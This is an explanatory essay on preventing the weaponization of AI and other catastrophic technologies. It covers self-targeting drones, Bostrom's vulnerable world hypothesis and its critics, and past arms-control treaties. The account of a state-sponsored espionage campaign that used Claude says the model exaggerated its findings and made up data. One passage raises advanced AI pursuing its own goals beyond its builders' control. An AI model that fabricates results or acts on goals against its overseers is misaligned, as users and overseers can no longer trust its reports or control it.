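# Whether humanity can prevent the weaponization of AI and other catastrophic technologies

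## What preventing weaponization means

Weaponization means adapting a technology to coerce or kill people. Most useful technologies, from metalworking to aviation, have been weaponized, and civilization survived each time. Nuclear weapons increased the danger after 1945, because a large nuclear war could ruin countries that had no part in it. Engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) may be dangerous on the same scale. A catastrophic technology is one whose use or misuse could devastate civilization, not only a city or a country.

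*The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) counts an event as a global catastrophe if it is a sudden disaster that governments and companies cannot control, if it sharply cuts the world's population, or if it brings down systems on which everyone depends. The concern extends beyond states. Martin Rees, the astronomer who wrote the book's preface, asks how societies can stay both free and secure once a small group, or even one person, could cause global devastation with biological or cyber tools.

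Whether humanity can prevent the weaponization of AI and other catastrophic technologies is an open question, and people disagree partly because they mean different things by "weaponization" and "prevent." By "weaponization," one person means killer drones, another bioterrorism, and another a single government controlling all superhuman machines.

### Three senses of the weaponization of AI

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flying toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people. Human operators had programmed it to fly to the station. Near the end of the flight, its software chose the specific target, most likely propane tanks, according to the Ukrainian officers and drone experts whom Kramer (2026) interviewed for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Earlier drones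 on both sides used AI only for the last stretch of the flight, after a remote pilot had chosen the target.

A weapon with AI inside it is usually called an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person switches it on, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It attacks when sensor readings match a stored "target profile". This definition doesn't require AI, so it includes landmines and the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. Except for mines, armies have mostly used such weapons against military objects, away from civilians, and with a supervisor who can call off the attack. The ICRC worries that AI, swarming and a wider range of targets will erode those limits. Kramer reports that some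 experts instead think a weapon that can recognize what it is about to hit is safer than an unguided shell.

AI can also help people to make or deliver some other weapon. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to break into computer networks. The group went after roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) puts the AI's share of the hands-on work at 80 to 90 percent, with humans choosing the targets and approving the main steps. The model also exaggerated its findings and at times made up data, so the attackers had to check everything. Strictly speaking this was spying, which neither coerces nor kills, but an intruder who can copy files can often destroy them too. By December 2026 the American FBI, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence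 to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), was writing that attackers had "weaponized" AI agents against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide. (The "super intelligence" in that title is only the term that a presidential order prescribes for AI in general, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.)

The biological version has not gone as far. Researchers have used an AI model to design working viruses that do not exist in nature. Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, reports that these infect only the bacterium *E. coli*, and that the model's training data left out viruses able to infect plants or animals. But *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, of users who hid their countries while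 asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. In testimony to a Senate committee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, said that advanced AI might act as a "malicious mentor" to non-experts. He added that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but raised the possibility that AI agents may help with some of the practical tasks too.

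The remaining sense involves no particular weapon. A state might gain so much from having the most advanced AI that others could no longer resist it, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. Exclusive access to a tool for breaking into networks is also an advantage, though well short of a decisive one. Anthropic released its Mythos model to only about 40 organizations because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. The US National Security Agency was one of the users, as Axios (2026) reported in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The Financial Times later reported that the agency was using it for offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

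Sources disagree about whether the advantage could ever become decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, treats this as plausible enough that it predicts rivals would disable a threatening AI project before it could succeed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how a marginal lead in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. History gives some support to each side. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI observes that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than single weapons have, while Mitre points out that adopting a technology well has tended to matter more than inventing it first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects that advanced AI will probably have its own goals, in which case the state that built it may not hold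 the advantage. Whichever view is right, there is a danger that governments will believe the first to build advanced AI will win everything, and act on that belief.

It matters which sense of weaponization a proposal addresses, because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, publishing a model that helps people build pathogens would ease the fear that one government will gain a decisive advantage by being the only one to have it. But it would also greatly increase the danger from pathogens, which grows with every person who has the model.

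### How AI compares with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

The usual precedents are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chemical weapons don't fit the definition of a catastrophic technology well, since a gas attack kills on the scale of a battlefield or a town, but they are a useful comparison because states have banned them by treaty.

All of these technologies are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Enriched uranium fuels power stations and bombs. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and it suffocated soldiers in the First World War. Viruses like the ones in Pappas's article might one day kill bacteria that antibiotics no longer can. The overlap is greater with AI. An inspector can tell a reactor from a warhead, but the same model finds software flaws for both attackers and defenders. For example, Anthropic used Claude to investigate the intrusions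 that Claude had carried out.

The main physical obstacle to getting a nuclear weapon has been producing the highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants. A biological weapon needs very little starting material because pathogens multiply. Companies that make DNA to order are one possible checkpoint. Many voluntarily screen requests for dangerous sequences, but in 2025 Microsoft found that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past the screening.

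AI is an awkward case because its hardware needs vary so widely. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, but running a small model takes very little hardware. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars and is sold to students and hobby developers. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but resellers do. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) presents this as a sign of how hard it is to deny such technology to an adversary.

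Each new warhead needs its own uranium or plutonium, so the thousandth is nearly as hard to make as the tenth, whereas software costs nothing to copy. ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing network security, came out in July 2026, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), a search of internet records up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and other legitimate testers, but removing the original clearly did not stop the spread. A frontier model therefore resembles a nuclear weapon while a company is training it, but is closer to a germ once the trained file gets out.

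### Why prevention depends on cooperation

Suppose two rival countries would both rather that neither had drones that choose their own targets than that both did. Each may still build them, to gain an edge if the other does not and to avoid falling behind if it does. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party follows its own interest and all end up with a result they like less than another they could have reached.

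The world also tends to get too little prevention because prevention is a global public good, one that benefits every country, including those that did not contribute. The absence of nuclear war is worth as much to a country that did nothing as to one that spent decades negotiating. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the work to others.

A third difficulty is the security dilemma, which can arise from fear alone. When one state acts to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure that its measures are defensive, so they arm in turn. Mitre sees this dilemma in the race for advanced AI, where the pursuit of superiority may cause the conflict it was meant to deter.

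The traditional way to prevent weaponization is arms control, in which states agree to limit the making, holding or use of weapons. These agreements usually need verification, which means gathering evidence on whether the parties are complying, because a state that disarms while its rival cheats is worse off than if it had never signed.

Within a country, someone who breaks a contract can be taken to court, and the police can enforce the ruling. No similar authority exists above countries. The United Nations Security Council can authorize force, but each of its five permanent members has a veto and all five have nuclear weapons, so it cannot act against the states that matter most. A treaty among great powers lasts as long as each of them thinks it is worth keeping. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Rees asks how much sovereignty nations will have to yield to new bodies modelled on the International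 Atomic Energy Agency or the World Health Organization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

### Four aims of prevention

"Preventing" a weapon can mean stopping anyone from inventing it, limiting who possesses it once the knowledge exists, or stopping its owners from using it. It can also mean limiting the damage after someone has used it, with vaccines, shelters, software repairs or other measures that keep an attack from becoming a catastrophe.

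These kinds of prevention have had different results with nuclear weapons. Preventing invention failed in 1945. Preventing possession has failed in ten countries: the nine that have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa, which built six and dismantled them around 1990. No other country is known to have had its own arsenal, though Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their soil until the mid-1990s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that today's nine held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki in August 1945. As for limiting the damage, no country has a defence that could stop a large missile attack.

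The aims can also work against each other. Many strategists credit the long record of non-use to deterrence, the certainty that a nuclear-armed victim would strike back. If they are right, preventing use has depended partly on the failure to prevent possession. A highly effective missile shield would limit damage but also make its owner freer to attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists such defences among the things that might give the leader in AI a decisive advantage.

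The four aims are not equally achievable for AI. Self-targeting drones already exist, so it is too late to prevent their invention, and the debate is about who may have them and what they may attack. AI-designed pathogens have been only partly developed. Biosecurity researchers quoted by Pappas want to prevent the dangerous part by restricting access to training data that would teach a model to make viruses more transmissible or more virulent. Proposals to prevent invention outright now mainly concern superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, but many planners assume that it is coming. The RAND strategy that Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 473* would have the United States keep its options open by funding both tools to verify possible agreements and emergency plans in case there are none.

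### The exact question

A record of success means little unless we specify a length of time and an acceptable rate of failure. Suppose the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in war is *p* every year, and the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* years without nuclear use is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of 81 years without use was 44 percent, so the record since 1945 cannot rule out a risk of that size. The same annual risk gives a 63 percent chance of at least one use over the next hundred years. Keeping the risk for the century to 1 percent would require an annual risk of about one in ten thousand.

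The number of people able to act matters just as much. If a thousand groups could each release an engineered pandemic, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the combined risk would be about one in a thousand a year, or nearly 10 percent over a century. Nobody demands such reliable prevention for ordinary cyberattacks, which succeed every day and cause losses that societies absorb.

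Asking whether humanity can prevent weaponization means asking whether governments, companies and everyone else with the means can achieve a specific aim for a specific technology, over a set period and with a set chance of failure. For nuclear weapons, the question is whether nine governments can avoid using any of their warheads indefinitely, at a yearly risk closer to one in ten thousand than to one in a hundred. For engineered pathogens, it is whether the world can stop every capable group from releasing one, for as long as the knowledge exists, with practically no failures. For autonomous weapons, it is whether armies can keep to agreed limits on targets in most wars, given that some will break them. For superintelligence, it is whether the few states and companies able to build it can hold off until someone knows how to control it, when a single defector might defeat the attempt.

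## The argument that dangerous science requires stronger global coordination

Some kinds of prevention fail if even one party defects. Since the 1950s, people have argued that this calls for more cooperation than sovereign states normally accept. An early version of the argument is *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote and Albert Einstein signed just before his death. Its eleven signatories thought lasting safety required abolishing war, which would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty." They expected that even if hydrogen bombs were banned, both sides would resume building them once a war began, since a side with the bomb would be sure to defeat a side without it. They still supported a ban as a first step because it would reduce fears of a surprise attack.

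The signatories were worried about governments, but half a century later Rees (2006), in *Dark Material*, a lecture in memory of the signatory Joseph Rotblat, warned about individuals too. He said millions of people would have the skills for biological or cyber attacks and wouldn't need large facilities, so a single fanatic could cause massive disruption. Scientists could still agree to hold off from some experiments, as molecular biologists did with gene-splicing in 1975. But the agreement would have to be worldwide, because otherwise the most dynamic researchers and companies would move to a more permissive country. In a later lecture, the University of Bath's *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, Rees doubted that anyone could enforce such rules everywhere, any more than drug laws or tax laws. In an earlier book, he had put the odds of present civilization lasting the century at "no better than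 50-50". The diplomat Crispin Tickell, reviewing that book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, had more faith in human ingenuity, though neither man based his view on a calculation.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom turned warnings of this kind into an argument whose premises critics can examine one at a time. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise technology policy.

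His main evidence for luck is a thought experiment called "easy nukes." In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful nuclear energy as "moonshine," which prompted him to come up with the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the thought experiment, a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object would have been enough.

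In Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. The American government might have banned nuclear physics, but the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out and told their friends. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients would have been no easier, since a modern society can't do without metal. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried anyway, with police raids, paid informants and on-the-spot executions for people caught with forbidden materials. Bostrom calls that the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear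 weapons until nobody can make any more.

Szilard could not tell from what he knew on his walk which of these worlds he lived in. The scientist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) adds a calculation that makes the real outcome look less inevitable. At wholesale prices, electricity containing as much energy as a one-kilotonne explosion costs only about $50,000. Nuclear weapons are expensive because the only known ways to release that energy all at once need rare materials, not because the energy itself is expensive.

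### The exact hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this case. Under this hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough from its "semi-anarchic default condition."

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by perhaps 15 percent, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh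 people's objections to drastic changes in government, and he thinks a disaster well short of extinction might be.

The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
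- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Even a very small share of people willing to cause a catastrophe can matter a great deal if enough people have the means. Suppose that one person in a million would use a doomsday weapon, and that people who can build one are no more or less willing than anyone else. If 10,000 people can build it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1 percent. If 10 million people can build it, the chance rises to 99.995 percent with no change in human nature, and on average ten of them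 would use it.

The assumption that ability and willingness are independent could be wrong in either direction. Years of training may screen out some unstable people, though Rees points out that technical education doesn't guarantee balanced judgment. Some attempts would also fail. A high failure rate would change the first result proportionally, but with ten willing people, even a 50 percent failure rate leaves the danger close to certain.

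### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four types of black ball technology, which call for different remedies. Technology that makes destruction easy for individuals is only one of them.

| Type and example | How devastation happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Malicious individuals or small groups get the means of mass destruction | Extremely effective policing in every country, plus global governance if any country refuses to provide it |
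| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use hugely destructive means | Global governance |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many actors each gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global governance, usually with ordinary regulation at home |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden danger | Neither remedy directly; caution helps if everyone who can use the technology shows it |

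Whether a weapon creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how destructive it is and how easy it is to make. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorists would be much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

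A Type 2a catastrophe could come from frightened governments, without any malicious loners. By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect some of its nuclear forces, especially missiles on submarines, to survive a surprise attack and strike back. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would have come through almost unharmed, or believed it would, and fear of being attacked first could have led either side to start a war. Stronger domestic policing would not have helped and might have done harm, since the bloodiest wars have been between states with enough control over their people to tax and conscript them efficiently.

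Type 2b is more like pollution, where the harm comes from many small contributions. If the climate were several times as sensitive to greenhouse gases as it is, the world might face 15 or 20 degrees of warming this century instead of about 3. Because no single driver or farmer could cause that much warming, governments could tolerate a few violators and fine polluters after the fact, without watching everyone all the time. But they would still need some way to stop each country from leaving the cuts to the others.

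In the strangelet scenario of Type 0, a particle accelerator experiment starts a chain reaction that converts ordinary matter, and eventually the whole planet, into "strange matter." Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. Before the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in an earlier one, which had concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

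The types can overlap. Suppose the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would. If the atmosphere had ignited, it would have been an accident, but Bostrom would class it as Type 2a because better coordination could have prevented it. He thinks a race to build superintelligence might create a similar problem, in which the leading developer has to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

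AI could also create a Type 1 vulnerability. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that models spread cheaply after their release. A widely available model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen would be close to "easy nukes." An agreement between the leading AI powers might end the race between them, but it would do nothing about copies already in circulation.

### Why Bostrom prefers two of the four remedies

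Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He finds the first two weak.

Stopping all technological development would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He does favour restraint in particular fields, such as laser isotope separation, which could let a country enrich uranium in a smaller plant with less energy. Slightly cheaper nuclear power, he argues, would not make up for the easier route to a bomb. But slowing dangerous inventions relative to protective ones mostly delays the danger. It is not a permanent solution if the protective technology is much harder to develop, or if attackers keep the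 advantage even after both sides have every possible technology.

How much a change in motives could achieve depends on the type of vulnerability. It might help with Type 2a, where only a few states have to change. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives looks less promising for Type 2b. Bostrom imagines a harmful action that saves everyone who takes it a fixed share of their income, and guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became more resistant, and it took 2 percent to tempt them instead of 1, this would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

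For Type 1, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing destroyers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The reduction is small because devastation has a threshold, and nobody knows how many destroyers it would take to reach it. Burglary has no such threshold, so halving the number of burglars should roughly halve the number of burglaries. Bostrom suggests using a log-uniform distribution, which treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If a new weapon lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, it is roughly as likely to kill one million as ten million, a hundred million or a billion. Killing 15 percent of humanity would take about 1,200 people with the weakest of these weapons and only one or two with the strongest, so the number needed varies over about three orders of magnitude.

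As an illustration, suppose there are *N* willing destroyers and the number needed is anywhere from 1 to 10^*m*, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The chance that *N* is enough is log₁₀*N* / *m*. Halving *N* lowers that chance by log₁₀2 / *m*, or about 0.30 / *m*, which is 10 percentage points over three orders of magnitude and 5 points over six. With 1,000 destroyers and three orders of magnitude, the risk falls from 100 to 90 percent, because the reduction helps only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000.

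These percentage points can be a large share of a smaller risk. With only ten destroyers and six orders of magnitude, halving the number of destroyers cuts the risk from about 17 percent to about 12 percent, or by almost a third. Bostrom's pessimism about changing motives therefore applies best to weapons that very many people can use. He accepts that screening could help in the first few years of a dangerous biological technology, when only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could use it.

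That leaves policing and global governance. He defines policing as the ability to intercept practically anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, which he thinks would require near-universal surveillance. He defines global governance as the ability to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to defect. Some dangers would require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, every country would have to stop its own citizens from making it, and some government would probably refuse, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Other measures, such as keeping discoveries secret or controlling materials, work only for some technologies. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die.

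Policing might also create new destroyers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalizes people. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and she invites aliens to invade. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and Ćirković offers it as a scenario for further research. Under Bostrom's log-uniform assumption, doubling the number of destroyers would add only 5 to 10 percentage points to the risk, the same amount that halving the number removes. Surveillance that caught most plotters could easily offset that. A tenfold increase would add 17 to 33 points and would be harder to offset.

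Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He doesn't claim that these measures would be best all things considered, and he acknowledges that he says almost nothing about their drawbacks, among them the possibility of a despotic world government that nobody could remove.

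### Why waiting for a clear warning may fail

Bostrom argues that there may not be enough time to reach an agreement if countries wait until a specific black ball comes into view before doing anything drastic. Someone has to explain why the agreement is necessary and answer objections. Governments then have to negotiate the terms and build the institutions. A few holdouts can delay this for decades, and by the time one of them is ready to join, another country may have changed its mind.

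The authorities might have only hours or days to act. In Bostrom's example, a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. In some cases the authorities might even have to act before the danger is widely accepted, because it leaves room for denial until it is too late, or because experts can't explain it publicly without telling people how to cause the destruction.

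Bostrom points out that the danger of nuclear war was obvious to both sides throughout the Cold War, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. A greater danger might produce a greater effort, but he thinks it would be risky to stake civilization on that. His own notes include a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Chemists had first warned of the damage in 1974. Thirteen years was fast enough for a problem that grew slowly, but it would be far too slow for a pathogen that anyone could make. The timing argument is therefore strongest for dangers that arrive suddenly. It is also stronger for institutions than for political will. Bostrom expects that the loss of a few cities would quickly produce public support for extreme measures, but governments would still need time to build a reliable system for carrying them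 out.

Governments might lose the chance to restrain AI before they agree that they need to act. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that restraint is feasible today partly because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, most of which sit in fairly few large data centres. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, with estimates of the rate ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. If a model needed 100,000 chips to train today and the trend continued, a single chip could train an equally capable model in the same time after about ten and a half years at the slow rate, or just under three at the fast one. This uncertainty is itself a reason for caution, because nobody can say how long a negotiation could safely take.

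Barnett adds that some steps are almost impossible to reverse. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, it can't prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. Governments might not recognize the point of no return until they have passed it.

He asks for much less than Bostrom's remedies would require. He wants governments to track chips, learn what AI companies are doing and open diplomatic channels, so that they could restrain AI later if they decided to. These steps would be a burden even if the danger never came, but a much smaller one than a halt. By contrast, Bostrom concedes that building a standby system for watching the whole population would risk tyranny even if its creators never meant to turn it on.

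### Doubts about the premises

The vulnerable world hypothesis is about every technology that humanity might ever develop, so no ordinary experiment can refute it. Nielsen observes that a real catastrophe would not prove it either, because people could still argue that the catastrophe had been avoidable. How dangerous a technology is may also depend on what else is in use at the time. Fire is less dangerous in a town with a fire brigade, and a pathogen is less dangerous to people whose immune systems recognize it.

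Nielsen nevertheless takes the hypothesis seriously. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis," which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction almost inevitable, even with today's weak governance. He thinks many supporters of technology assume this without giving reasons. For him, which hypothesis is right depends mainly on whether there are undiscovered "recipes for ruin," meaning simple, cheap instructions for causing a catastrophe.

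One objection is that if such recipes were possible, one would already have occurred by accident. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter has ever occurred, and those arose at random, whereas a person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each protected by a thin layer of oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would find the idea absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Then anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. As a real-life parallel, he cites Admiral William Leahy, a former physics and chemistry teacher who predicted that the atomic bomb would "never go off."

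These examples are a good answer to anyone who dismisses black balls as far-fetched. But they aren't evidence of how common black balls are, so someone who started out thinking them very rare has little reason to change their mind.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had never seen a data series for guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes that supported the common claim that technology is giving small groups more and more power to do harm. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. On one index, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar.

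Kelly probably goes too far. In 2015 an airline co-pilot deliberately crashed his plane in the Alps and killed 149 other people, although an arsonist in a wooden city might have killed as many centuries ago. But Hanson is right to ask for data, which are hard to get. In 2002 Rees bet $1,000 that by 2020 a single case of biological error or terrorism would have killed a million people, according to the New York Press. The psychologist Steven Pinker later took the other side. Rees (2021) returned to the bet in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* in June 2021. The winner was still in question because, although Covid-19 had killed well over a million people, nobody had established whether it started with a laboratory accident.

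The best reply to Hanson is that Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't require a rising trend. In 1944, a chart of the deadliest single bombs would not have shown that the atomic bomb was coming a year later. Still, a flat trend is some evidence against the claim that the danger is already growing, and the case for drastic measures soon depends on that claim more than Bostrom's argument does. Since Hanson wrote, freely available AI hacking tools have given small groups more reach, but so far this has led to more break-ins, not mass death.

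Hanson also cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law." He fears that policies designed for extreme, unlikely disasters will turn out badly, partly because stronger governance risks extreme, unlikely disasters of its own. This is a serious problem for anyone weighing two sets of tiny probabilities, but it applies less to the modest measures Bostrom suggests starting with, such as better laboratory oversight and staff background checks, which could be worthwhile even if the world is not vulnerable.

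*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, could defeat an engineered pathogen. If an urn holds one black ball, representing a dangerous invention, and one ball representing its antidote, a person drawing one at a time will get the black ball first half the time, but a person drawing both at once will always have the antidote ready. In this model, wider and faster research makes people safer.

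The conclusion follows if every black ball has an antidote that works in time. Bostrom agrees that protective technology can end a vulnerability, but doubts that any exists for nuclear weapons. An antidote must also reach people before the weapon does, and after a vaccine is invented, billions of people still have to receive it. Faster research would also leave governments less time to negotiate about the dangers that have no antidote.

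**Predicting dangerous technologies.** Ćirković disputes that invention is a blind draw from an urn. He proposes mapping which possible technologies lead to which others, as the "tech tree" in a strategy game does. Researchers could then identify the black balls, or catastrophic technologies, in advance and avoid developing them. Bostrom thinks that giving up technology in general is hopeless. Ćirković compares him to a driver who despairs of repairing a car because it has tens of thousands of parts, when a good mechanic only knows what each group of parts does and which tend to fail. Engineers already use patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations to forecast developments in single industries such as aerospace.

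The space of all possible technologies may be too complicated to map. Ćirković answers this objection with a list of confident predictions that turned out wrong, such as the philosopher Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. He admits that this doesn't prove the map is possible, but thinks the burden of proof is on the sceptics.

Bostrom had partly anticipated the proposal. He suggests that the balls' textures might give some clue to their colours, and his warning about laser isotope separation relies on such a clue. The clues are worse for technologies further in the future. Rees notes that the inventors of the laser didn't foresee its use in eye surgery, and that the discoverer of X-rays wasn't looking for a way to see through flesh. Even a correct forecast can leave out the most important fact. H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel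 that, as Ćirković points out, inspired Szilard, but Wells could not have known whether building a bomb would take a national industry or just a battery and a piece of glass.

Publishing a detailed map would also be dangerous, because it would show the apocalyptic residual the easiest routes to mass destruction. Keeping it secret would bring back Szilard's problem of persuading people to stop without telling them why. Even if the map's makers solved that problem, every country able to develop the dangerous technologies on the map would have to agree not to, and would want some assurance that the others were keeping their word.

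## What arms control and other treaties have achieved

Governments have often agreed to give up a weapon, and some have let foreign inspectors check their compliance. Bostrom and others who want stronger global governance think catastrophic technologies need more cooperation than states have ever managed. Past treaties show how far states have already cooperated, though they cannot settle what states will do in future.

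Membership alone is a poor measure of success because countries readily sign bans on things they never wanted. The table compares eight agreements by which countries joined, whether they gave up anything of military or economic value, whether anyone checked compliance, and whether the agreement lasted.

| Agreement | Who joined | What they gave up | Checks | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nobody, because the Soviet Union refused | National control of atomic energy, had it passed | Inspectors with wide access, had it passed | It never began |
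| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Nearly every country, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | The option of a bomb, for all but five members | International inspectors | Yes, but North Korea left in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nearly every country | Germ weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly kept | None | Yes, on paper |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Every UN member | Profitable chemicals that damage the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | Yes, and it became stricter |
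| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All but a handful of countries | More than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents | International inspectors | Yes, with violations |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Over 100 countries, including the United States, Russia and China | A weapon that hardly any army had yet bought | None | Yes |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | About 160 countries, but not the United States, Russia or China | A cheap weapon in wide use | Members' own reports | Five members left by early 2026 |
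| New START, 2010 | The United States and Russia | Deployed strategic warheads above 1,550 each | On-site inspections until 2020 | It expired in February 2026 |

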